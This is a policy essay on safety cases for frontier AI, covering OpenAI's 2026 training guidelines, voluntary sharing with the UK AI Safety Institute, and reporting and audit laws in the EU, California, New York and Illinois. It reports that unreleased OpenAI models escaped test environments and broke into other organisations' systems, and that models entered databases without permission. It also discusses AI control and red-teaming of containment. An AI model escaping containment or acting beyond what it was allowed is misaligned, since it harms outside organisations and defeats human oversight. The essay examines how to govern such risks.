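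In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Then some of its models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. OpenAI had not yet released these models, so a rule about deployment could not have prevented the attacks. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying in August that it needed to go beyond the current framework. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models were misaligned to various degrees. OpenAI paused the training of its Astra model for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold.

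OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities make AI systems harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. The company was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into rules.

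A Chinese press report by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure, which applies both to starting a run and to continuing one:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent that looks for holes in it and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
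4. Internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

The company should have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that the leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI had already begun to implement the guidelines and expected to revise them. It promised to publish the results of investigations into serious incidents, whereas oversight bodies and auditors would see the safety case itself.

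The written dissent and the individual vetoes are stronger than anything in the 2024 design by Buhl and colleagues, which gives the final decision to senior management as a group, so a worried executive could be overruled. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the head of safety could stop a run alone. Reviewers could also compare the dissent with the training team's account, which would help if they have little time to investigate for themselves.

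Both measures depend on people being willing to object, and OpenAI's recent record gives some reason to doubt that they would be. Two employees had warned executives about weak security months before the escapes, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. A veto should counter this kind of pressure, but the people who would hold the veto might be the ones applying the pressure.

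Soon after the guidelines appeared, it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and denied that the dismissals concerned safety. Whatever the cause, an employee asked to write a dissent would probably think about what happened to them.

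It is also somewhat unclear who does the underlying work at OpenAI. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### From release to training

Buhl and colleagues also saw a use for safety cases before training, but the commitment they proposed covers only deployment. OpenAI goes further by asking for a safety case before a training run, which partly addresses the complaint by Feakins and colleagues about cases for finished models.

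A safety case written before training cannot use tests of the model, the main evidence in the imaginary cyber example, because the model does not exist yet. Its writers have to forecast the model's capabilities from earlier models and argue that the safeguards around the training run would hold even if the forecast were wrong. If they have to renew the case during training, they can test intermediate versions of the model and rely less on the forecast. The company then has to decide how much the model may improve before training stops for a new review. If reviews are too rare, the case describes a much weaker model than the one in training, but reviewing too often leaves expensive computers idle and puts reviewers under the same pressure they would face before a launch.

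Anthropic and Google DeepMind have extended their reviews only as far as internal deployment. These reviews can stop employees from using a dangerous model, but a model undergoing reinforcement learning already acts in computer environments before anyone deploys it. OpenAI's experience suggests that developers should make a separate decision about this training period.

On the other parts of the 2024 design, Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to the proposed commitment, because an inadequate safety case blocks general release. Anthropic has gone further than Google DeepMind in publishing its reasoning and letting outsiders criticise it. Neither company has adopted a numerical risk threshold like the one Buhl and colleagues sketched.

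OpenAI has since proposed shared rules under which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would lie or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

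## Sharing safety cases in confidence with the UK AI Safety Institute

A developer can show its safety case to a government body even if no law requires it to. In Britain the obvious recipient is AISI, which would review the case in confidence. If AISI found the argument unconvincing, the developer could revise it, postpone the launch or go ahead anyway.

Buhl and colleagues recommended in 2024 that developers start producing and sharing safety cases and that governments encourage them to do so. Developers could share safety cases voluntarily without waiting for Parliament to legislate, and AISI might spot mistakes that the developers' own reviewers had missed. But developers could decline to take part or stop at any time.

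### What each side would gain

The main benefit for the government is practice in assessing safety cases. Officials who had never read one for a frontier model would be badly placed to approve or reject one. Buhl and colleagues argue that compulsory reporting would give regulators this experience before they needed enforcement powers, and the same applies to cases that companies volunteer. An official who misjudges a case at this stage gives bad advice, but the same mistake under a licensing scheme could let a dangerous system onto the market or keep a safe one off it.

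AISI would need to question the people who wrote a safety case, because reading it would not teach officials everything the writers know. Buhl and colleagues expect developers to know more about frontier AI than governments do, and to learn it sooner. They also warn that some of this knowledge is hard to pass on even when companies have to share information. For example, an official who read only Anthropic's first sabotage risk report would miss most of what its writers learned from talking to colleagues.

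The developer would get a second opinion from a reviewer that has seen its competitors' models. AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025). In the hypothetical cyber case, AISI might know that a similar model from another company had done much better once testers improved its scaffolding. AISI could not reveal the other company's secrets, but it could tell the developer that its tests were probably too weak.

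AISI's lack of a veto may also make developers more candid, because a company seeking advice rather than a licence has less reason to hide the weakest parts of its argument and gets better advice by pointing them out. This depends on the company trusting AISI not to share the document with anyone who could later use it against the company. A government considering new AI laws would find it hard to guarantee this permanently.

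### Why the cases would be confidential

A full safety case contains trade secrets. The one for the imaginary model describes its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. It also contains the scripts and results of the hacking tests, which could show an attacker what the model is good at. A case for a more dangerous model would be more sensitive, because it would have to describe how well the safeguards work and where they fail. Another reason to keep the test tasks private is that if they end up in the training data of later models, those models may score well because they have seen the answers.

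Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check both the developer and the reviewer. Buhl and colleagues argue that when a safety case is long, technical and partly secret, outsiders have trouble judging whether a regulator reviewed it properly. They suggest that a regulator could publish guidance on how it reviews cases, explain individual decisions or let someone audit its work. AISI could publish guidance and allow audits without revealing anything about a particular model. Explaining its opinion of one case would be harder, since the explanation might disclose the weakness that justified keeping the case secret.

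### What an agreement would have to cover

AISI and the developer would probably start with a memorandum of understanding, a written and usually non-binding agreement on how they will work together. It would specify when AISI receives the safety case, whether AISI can rerun the tests, and who else in government may read the case.

Suppose AISI concludes that a model would help untrained people attack a power grid, and the developer decides to release it anyway. The officials who protect the grid could still prepare, but only if AISI is allowed to warn them. An agreement that kept everything inside AISI would rule out the most useful thing the government could do at that stage. AISI could avoid this by reserving the right to pass on warnings without sharing the underlying document.

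The agreement should also settle whether AISI may say publicly that it disagreed with the developer. Public criticism is one of the few forms of pressure available to an institute without legal powers. If the agreement forbids it, the developer could advertise that AISI had reviewed its safety case without mentioning that AISI found it inadequate.

The parties would then need a secure way to share the case. They could use an encrypted system that records who opens each file, or AISI's staff could read the case on the developer's premises. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, suggested something close to the second option in November 2026, when he told a parliamentary committee that independent experts might work inside AI companies to check how the companies manage risk. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Reviewers inside the company could question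 the writers directly, and the company would not have to send its secrets anywhere. But the reviewers might become reluctant to criticise people they worked beside every day, a problem that internal safety teams already have.

Other readers, such as academics and businesses that build on the model, would get a redacted version. They would have to trust that the developer had removed only sensitive material. AISI, which would have both versions, could tell them whether the missing passages changed the conclusion. Disputes over redaction have already reached Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The public cannot tell whether such redactions are justified.

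Useful feedback would probably take longer to establish than the other arrangements. At first AISI might do little more than receive cases and learn from them. Even experienced reviewers need time, and the outside reviews of Anthropic's 2025 report and Google DeepMind's case each took more than two months. A company that sent AISI its finished case six weeks before a launch would probably get comments after the model was in use. Those comments could improve the next case, but AISI would have to see early drafts to influence the current launch. After reading cases from several companies, AISI could publish advice about common mistakes without identifying the companies that made them.

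### AISI's plan to study safety cases

AISI itself proposed a research programme in August 2024. In *Safety cases at AISI*, it said it wanted to become a hub for work on safety case sketches, which set out the arguments and evidence that researchers would expect for a particular safety method. The sketches would cover models more advanced than those of the time and focus on the dangers of people losing control of AI systems and of systems acting with a high degree of autonomy. AISI believed that nobody could yet write a full safety case for such models because the necessary science did not exist.

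Through the hub, AISI's researchers would write sketches themselves, advise other groups and bring them together, and informally look for flaws in the results. The programme started with two frontier AI companies, which AISI did not name, and several research organisations. Apollo Research worked on evaluations that examine a model's internal workings, and the Centre for the Governance of AI worked on the kinds of evidence a safety case could use. Redwood Research worked on AI control, which means restricting and monitoring a model so that it cannot do serious harm even if it tries.

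AISI used control to illustrate what a sketch should contain. A red team would try to break the system that contains the model, and if it failed, that would count as evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on details such as where the developer uses the model, which controls are in place and whether the red team can keep refining its jailbreaks. A single failed attempt is very weak evidence. AISI therefore wanted sketches to specify these details, even if the writers had to guess them, because flaws are easier to find in a specific argument than in a general one. It also wanted a separate argument that the red team was capable and had good reason to try hard.

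AISI acknowledged that a sketch full of guessed details applies to fewer systems than a general template does, and it expected to need both. The cyber template described earlier, which AISI treats as part of its own work, is an example of a general template.

AISI intended to publish the sketches where possible so that companies, academics and campaigners could inspect and build on them. When a collaboration was too sensitive for that, it would arrange for people with different expertise to examine the work privately and would then publish the parts it could. It favoured openness partly because researchers disagree strongly about how likely severe risks are and whether particular safety methods work. Public discussion lets people on each side criticise the same argument, including those AISI and the developer might not choose for a confidential review.

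AISI's role differed from that of a nuclear regulator, which receives a finished safety case for a particular plant from the company that wants to operate it and must reach a decision. AISI would help write arguments about hypothetical systems, partly by assuming the results of experiments nobody had run, and no launch would depend on its opinion.

The skills also overlap only in part. Reviewing sketches teaches people to notice missing steps, such as the template's lack of an argument connecting its claim about novel attacks to its evidence, but it gives them less practice at finding where a company is wrong about its own facts. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct such a mistake in its 2025 report. Work on a hypothetical model could not have revealed that mistake.

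### AISI's view in 2025 and the evidence of sharing since

AISI's 2025 paper *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* considered how developers could use safety cases to put their safety frameworks into practice. Buhl and colleagues at AISI, a different team from the 2024 paper's but with the same first author, wrote in a summary that safety cases were probably most useful at that point for decisions inside companies. They could imagine developers later sharing cases with third parties and publishing them in some form, as developers already did with model cards, which describe a new model and its test results.

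AISI has no power of approval in either of the team's examples. In one, a developer writes a case to check that a new system meets the commitments in its safety framework, and might send the case to a third party for red-teaming. In the other, engineers consult a case while deciding whether to train a model to refuse requests for help with stealing money from a bank. The team also repeated that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case, so a developer that wanted to share one in 2025 could have offered only a provisional version.

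By November 2026, AISI still had little confidence in the underlying methods. It warned the Prime Minister in a letter that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). With this view, AISI could hardly endorse a complete safety case for a much more capable model, but it could still tell the developer which parts of the argument were weakest.

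Some developers have shown outsiders substantial safety arguments. Google DeepMind published its case that a model was unable to scheme, and Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 Risk Report. These examples suggest that commercial secrecy need not prevent sharing. They are weaker evidence about sharing with a government, because METR is a nonprofit that Anthropic chose to work with and Google DeepMind's case was public.

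AISI's record of testing models doesn't show that developers have shared safety cases with it either. A developer can give AISI access to a model for testing without explaining why it considers the model safe. AISI may then find a dangerous capability and not know whether the developer has already allowed for it. If AISI also had the safety case, it could see which claim its result contradicted. A proper review needs access to the model as well as the safety case, because with the case alone AISI would have to take the developer's test scores on trust.

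### Dependence on goodwill

Access to models has been unreliable from the start, which is a bad sign for document sharing. At the November 2023 summit where Britain launched AISI, developers agreed to let governments test models before deployment. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the following year, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that AISI had been unable to get this access to some developers' models. The MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused. This might have embarrassed developers into cooperating, but it could not have forced them to.

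*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September 2026 that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to review the models first because the companies were American.

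Even a temporary refusal of this kind can do harm, because a review that begins after the launch cannot inform the decision to launch. The episode also shows that a company willing to share its safety case with the UK institute might still withhold it because its own government objects. Safety cases could be even more likely than model access to draw such objections, because they may describe security weaknesses that the US government would prefer not to share abroad.

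Two months later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argued that AISI had been highly effective but that its way of working was under threat because it has no legal power to make companies share their models.

Even if relations were good, voluntary sharing could also give AISI too favourable a view of the industry. Companies with strong safety cases have the most to gain from sharing them, and companies with weak ones can avoid criticism by keeping them private, so AISI would see an unusually good selection. AISI would also have a reason to soften its comments, because a developer that disliked one review could decline the next. It would need some of the independence that internal auditors need, but would have less protection than an auditor who reports to the board.

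### The 2026 committee report and the government's position

MPs examined these arrangements in October 2026. They questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with AISI, and then questioned AISI itself, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published the first report from this inquiry, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November.

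The committee praises AISI's work but says that AISI "is not a regulator". It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differ. Such a difference would arise if AISI rejected the imaginary cyber case and the developer disagreed. The committee thinks that the government, which answers to Parliament, should decide which risks society should accept.

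The MPs identify ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The fifth is the absence of evidence, before release, that a model is safe. A safety case would be one way to fill it, but the list asks for evidence of safety without naming a particular kind of document, so a developer might also fill it with test results or an outside audit. Three of the other gaps would limit what AISI could do with a safety case even if it received one:

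- AISI has no statutory power to obtain access to models, so it might be unable to rerun the tests that a case relies on.
- Britain has not defined acceptable risk, so AISI and the developer could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the model is safe enough.
- The government lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment, so a failed case need not change anything.

Filling the fifth gap alone would therefore give AISI better information but leave the developer in charge. The committee proposes a combination of measures, including targeted legislation and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It also recognises that British law can achieve only a limited amount, because firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make a safety case a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would have much less influence over how a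 Californian company trains the model or uses it internally.

The government has wavered on legislation. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models. In July 2025 a minister who was asked about compulsory testing before deployment repeated that the government would bring forward an AI law (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). In April 2026, however, when an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop systems with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) replied that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and described AISI's role as building evidence to inform the government's decisions.

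The promised law had still not appeared by October, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The government had gained a power to make some AI safety regulations, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but had not used it. In a September letter to Byrne, Narayan (2026), by then the minister for AI, had said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

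Burnham went further on 30 November, twelve days after the committee's report. His remarks were not a formal reply to it, though Byrne told him that his principles echoed many of the committee's. Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails, including that independent experts can check whether developers are managing their risks. AISI would also publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Such standards could eventually specify what a developer should send to a government institute and when. For now, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they could decline.

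## Compulsory reports that give a regulator information but no veto

A government could stop its institute from depending on developers' goodwill without giving anyone the power to block a release. Buhl and colleagues describe a rule that requires a developer to submit a safety case when it deploys a frontier model, but does not let the regulator penalise the developer or restrict the model because of the case's contents. Refusing to submit a case would be illegal, but a developer that submitted a weak one could still launch on schedule.

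Compulsory reporting without a veto is proposed as an interim measure while officials learn to review safety cases. The government would expand the regulator's powers only if evidence appeared that future frontier models posed serious risks. In the meantime, the regulator could use what it learned about the best current safety practices to write rules for less advanced systems.

The regulator would see weak safety cases as well as strong ones, unlike an institute that relies on voluntary submissions. But companies would probably be somewhat less candid, because a company that has to file a safety case may only want to finish the paperwork. It also knows that officials are collecting evidence about whether they need a veto, much of it from the companies themselves.

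In the hypothetical cyber case, a regulator that found the hacking exercises too easy could tell the developer and ask ministers for stronger powers, but it could not delay the release.

### Which information would go to whom

Buhl and colleagues refer readers to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) for the details of information sharing. Markus Anderljung is an author of both papers. The earlier paper lists facts that developers should report, sorted by who should receive them, with examples for cybersecurity and biology, but it does not propose safety cases.

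| Information | Examples for cybersecurity | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training datasets, hardware, data centre locations, whether the model is meant for offensive use | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety evaluations, evidence that the model can find and exploit vulnerabilities, reports of stolen model weights | Government, other developers and independent experts |
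| Mitigations | Security standards, staff screening, controls on who can use the model | Government, other developers and independent experts |

The split is meant to protect trade secrets. If a model helped someone break into a network, competitors would learn what it had done but not how the developer had trained it. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, and they leave the exact boundary open. For example, a new technique for making a model follow instructions reduces risk, which is a reason to share it with other developers, but it also makes the model more useful, which is a reason for its inventor to keep it secret.

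Other developers would receive information only if they contributed some themselves, which would give each company a reason to take part. Independent experts would get roughly the same safety information as the developers and would advise officials on what to ask for. Within government, a cybersecurity agency might receive the cyber reports and a biosecurity agency the biological ones, so that no single office would hold everything.

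Kolt and colleagues describe a voluntary route to reporting and a legal one. On the voluntary route, developers could remove their names from embarrassing reports before competitors saw them, although the government would normally still know who wrote each one. Developers might also pay a deposit on joining, which would be refunded in stages as long as they took part in good faith. On the legal route, a safe harbour would protect companies from liability arising from their reports, the government would fund staff to analyse the reports, and companies that misreported negligently or deliberately would face penalties. Regulator-approved auditors could help detect misreporting.

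Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a duty to disclose test results may discourage developers from testing thoroughly, and the safe harbour responds to this problem. It solves only part of it, because a bad result can still damage a company's reputation or lead officials to ask for stricter rules. A law would also have to specify a minimum amount of testing, or developers could have fewer dangers to report simply because they tested less.

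### What a safety case would add

If the developer in the cyber example reported everything on this list, the regulator would have the model's scores on the hacking exercises, the developer's assessment of possible attackers and a description of its safeguards. The regulator might not learn why the developer chose a cybersecurity apprentice as the benchmark, or why it thought exercises on deliberately weakened systems resembled attacks on a real power grid. Officials would have to reconstruct the developer's argument before they could criticise it, and their version might be stronger than the one the developer had relied on.

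The list also includes information that a safety case for a single system could easily leave out, such as near misses and training runs that have not started. Officials who read only safety cases might miss a pattern of similar incidents at several companies. A regulator would therefore have good reason to require both safety cases and the other reports. The developer would explain in the safety case how it interprets the facts, and the other reports would help officials check that interpretation.

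### The 2023 executive order

Buhl and colleagues presented compulsory safety cases as a possible extension of a duty that already existed in the United States. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, available from the government publisher GovInfo, told the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of the most powerful models report to the federal government on a continuing basis. The reports would cover:

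- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives

Until the government defined the scope more precisely, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster also had to report it.

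The order required only disclosure. A developer had to describe the measures it had taken to meet its safety objectives, but it did not have to show that it had met them or that they were strict enough. The testing requirement was also weak at first. Until the government published guidance on red-teaming, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, such as biological weapons and the discovery of software vulnerabilities, so a company that had run no such tests had nothing to report. The cyber scores in the imaginary case would have qualified.

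President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, ending the duty about three months after Buhl and colleagues proposed building on it. A 2026 order is meant to expand voluntary oversight of advanced models but stops short of licensing or compulsory approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. An interim measure that depends on one president's order may end before officials have learned much from it. The later American reporting duties came from state legislatures, whose laws are harder to undo.

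### The European model report

The European Union came closest to requiring a safety argument. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce their large-scale risks. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must give the EU's AI Office a model report for each of these models.

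In that report, the company must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, including its safety margins. It must also describe foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. These requirements correspond closely to the objectives, arguments and scope of a safety case. In the cyber example, the developer would have to defend the apprentice benchmark and say how much scaffolding could improve before its conclusion no longer held.

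The European report does not fit the interim role exactly. Signing the Code is voluntary, although the duties in the Act are mandatory. The European Commission can also fine a company that breaches the Act and require it to restrict or withdraw a model, which are powers that Buhl and colleagues would have withheld at this stage. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before a release, but a poor justification could help show that the company had broken the law.

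### California's SB 53

American states chose safety frameworks rather than safety cases. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on having developers publish and implement these frameworks. California acted first, with a September 2025 law usually called SB 53.

The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's database of AI laws. The count includes later tuning, which would put the imaginary model over the threshold, since its initial training used exactly 10^26. Most of the demanding duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took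 part. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It does this every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

Developers do not have to argue in any of these documents that the risk is acceptable. In the cyber example, the developer could comply by reporting that the model scored below the apprentice and that external testers took part. It could publish this on launch day, which would leave outsiders no time to object beforehand.

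California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and two of the possible violations give the state some control over the content of a safety argument. One is making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company might therefore be penalized for calling the risk low after its own reviewers had rejected the cyber exercises, but not for making a mistaken argument that it sincerely and reasonably believed.

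A developer can also violate SB 53 by failing to follow its own safety framework. If that framework made an adequate safety case a condition of release, as Google DeepMind's does for some models, releasing a model without one could break state law, so a voluntary promise would become enforceable. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore gives cautious companies some reason to promise less, and a penalty of $1 million is small for a large developer.

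### New York's RAISE Act

New York nearly adopted a stricter law. The version its legislature passed in June 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The state's attorney general could have sought a court order against the developer and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The developer would also have had to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat its tests. This version did not require a safety case either, but a developer accused of taking an unreasonable risk would have needed a similar argument.

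The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which became law in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The changes brought the act much closer to California's law, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires nearly the same framework, release summaries and confidential reports on internal use as California's law. It drops the ban on unreasonable risk and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

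From January 2027, the act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's identity, owners, addresses and contacts, and need not include evidence of safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

The more important difference from California may be that New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by developers. The office can consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It might use this power to request safety cases, although the act does not mention them and a developer could challenge such a broad reading.

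### Illinois's compulsory audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to pass such a law and the first to require yearly independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*). The law firm Akerman compares the approach to American securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves investors to judge it.

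The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to the unredacted documents and has it assess whether the developer has substantially complied with its disclosure duties. Those duties include following the framework and making no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore discover that a published summary went beyond the evidence. It would not have to decide whether the risk was acceptable or whether the framework was strict enough. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR went further and gave its own opinion of the risk.

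Kolt and colleagues suggested regulator-approved auditors, whereas under the Illinois bill the developer chooses and pays its own. The bill limits this conflict of interest by prohibiting financial ties between developer and auditor and any payment that depends on the result. A yearly audit may also come months after a release, so it is better suited to checking whether a company keeps its promises than to challenging a single launch.

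### From information to stronger powers

The reasoning behind SB 53 resembles the interim plan of Buhl and colleagues. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to help by producing evidence for later policy, while companies design their own precautions and the state checks their claims.

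Singer and colleagues write that models have exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and entered external databases without permission, turning hypothetical risks into serious, documented concerns. This evidence seems close to meeting the condition that Buhl and colleagues set for expanding a regulator's powers.

California's reporting rules could miss serious incidents. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's deception of the developer that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer probably does not have to report a model that escapes a test environment and breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did in 2026, if nobody is hurt, the damage stays below $1 billion and the model has not deceived the developer. New York's original bill defined incidents more broadly and could have covered a critical failure of technical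 controls even without injuries. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and that it must strengthen its system for evaluating models.

The state also needs people who can interpret what it receives. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but not the summaries about internal use, which could therefore go unread. People with the necessary expertise are scarce, and companies want them too. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a third has joined OpenAI.

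New York and Illinois have a formal way for reports to lead to new rules. Their agencies must publish yearly reports that include any changes they recommend to the law, starting in January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. Congress could act sooner. A discussion draft from June 2026 would make the three states' approach national, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. Federal officials would then receive more disclosures but would still have to work out for themselves why a developer considered its model safe enough.

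## Checking compliance with an argument instead of specific rules

If a country goes beyond reporting and legally requires developers to keep the risk from their models acceptable, a regulator has to determine whether each developer complies. The regulator could prescribe tests and safeguards and check that the developer used them, or it could let the developer choose its own methods and explain in a safety case why they are enough. Buhl and colleagues compare these two approaches at length.

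*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a similar choice with driving. A legislature can set a motorway speed limit of 70 miles per hour or tell people to drive at a reasonable speed. A camera can enforce the limit, but a person has to consider the road, the weather and the car to judge whether a speed was reasonable.

In the imaginary cyber case, a rule might name the hacking exercises, specify the tools that testers must give the model, and set the highest score at which a model may be released. With a safety case, the developer would make these choices itself and defend them to the regulator. Either approach can lead to a fine, a refused licence or a finding of negligence.

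### How the two approaches compare

The main argument for safety cases is that rules about AI go out of date quickly. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a rough way to identify the next generation. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the same month the governor vetoed the bill. The model improved mainly by learning to reason for longer before answering. Its small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). Nearly every major AI regulation then in force or in draft also relied on the assumption that bigger initial training runs drive progress, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out.

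That threshold determined which models the law covered, not how developers had to test them. But a testing rule could have failed in the same way if it had required tests of only a model's quick answers. A developer writing a safety case for o1 would have had to explain why its tests suited a model that gives better answers when it reasons for longer.

Rules also give companies little reason to look for better safeguards. One sample rule in Schuett and colleagues requires developers to tune their models with human feedback, which companies have used to make models refuse harmful requests. The same chapter cites later research suggesting that changing how a model internally represents harmful behaviour may work better. A company bound by the rule would have to keep using human feedback even if it found a better method. Under a safety case regime, it could switch and cite the new results, provided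 the regulator was willing to accept an unfamiliar method.

Safety cases make the developer responsible for finding adequate methods, and the developer usually has more staff, money and information than the regulator. This is especially important for capability evaluations, because the best way to draw out a model's abilities can differ between models, and the people who built the model tend to know which methods work. A developer that chose its own tests also cannot excuse a disaster by saying it followed instructions. However, Schuett and colleagues warn that shifting responsibility to companies can leave gaps in accountability. After an accident, the developer and the regulator could blame each other, since the developer wrote the safety argument and the regulator accepted it.

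Rules are easier for outsiders to understand than safety cases because they are usually public and fairly short. They also lead to more consistent decisions. Suppose two developers' models get the same score on the hacking exercises, but one developer compares its model with an apprentice and the other with an experienced professional. If a different reviewer finds each argument reasonable, the companies could face different demands for the same result. This would not happen if the regulator had set one comparison for both.

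Regulators can sometimes avoid both problems by checking outcomes directly. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of reading medical scans, where a regulator could measure an AI system's performance and set a minimum standard. It adds that most human activities have no agreed measure of this kind. Catastrophes pose a further difficulty because the regulator wants to act before they occur. The regulator therefore has to judge a prediction, and people can disagree about predictions in good faith.

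Showing that a rule has been followed usually takes developers less work than making a safety case, although a badly written rule may force them to do useless work. For the regulator, rules take a lot of work to write and keep up to date, whereas every safety case needs its own review. Joshua Clymer, a co-author of *Safety Cases*, notes in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* that nuclear safety cases run to hundreds of pages and that reviewing them is very slow.

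Buhl and colleagues are undecided about whether specific rules or safety cases are easier to game. Companies can exploit loopholes in rules, as Volkswagen did when it built diesel cars that cut their emissions during official tests. An AI developer might keep its training computation just below a legal threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several open questions that would make this easier, such as whether to count the computation used to produce synthetic training data. With a safety case, a developer could instead persuade the reviewer to accept a weak argument.

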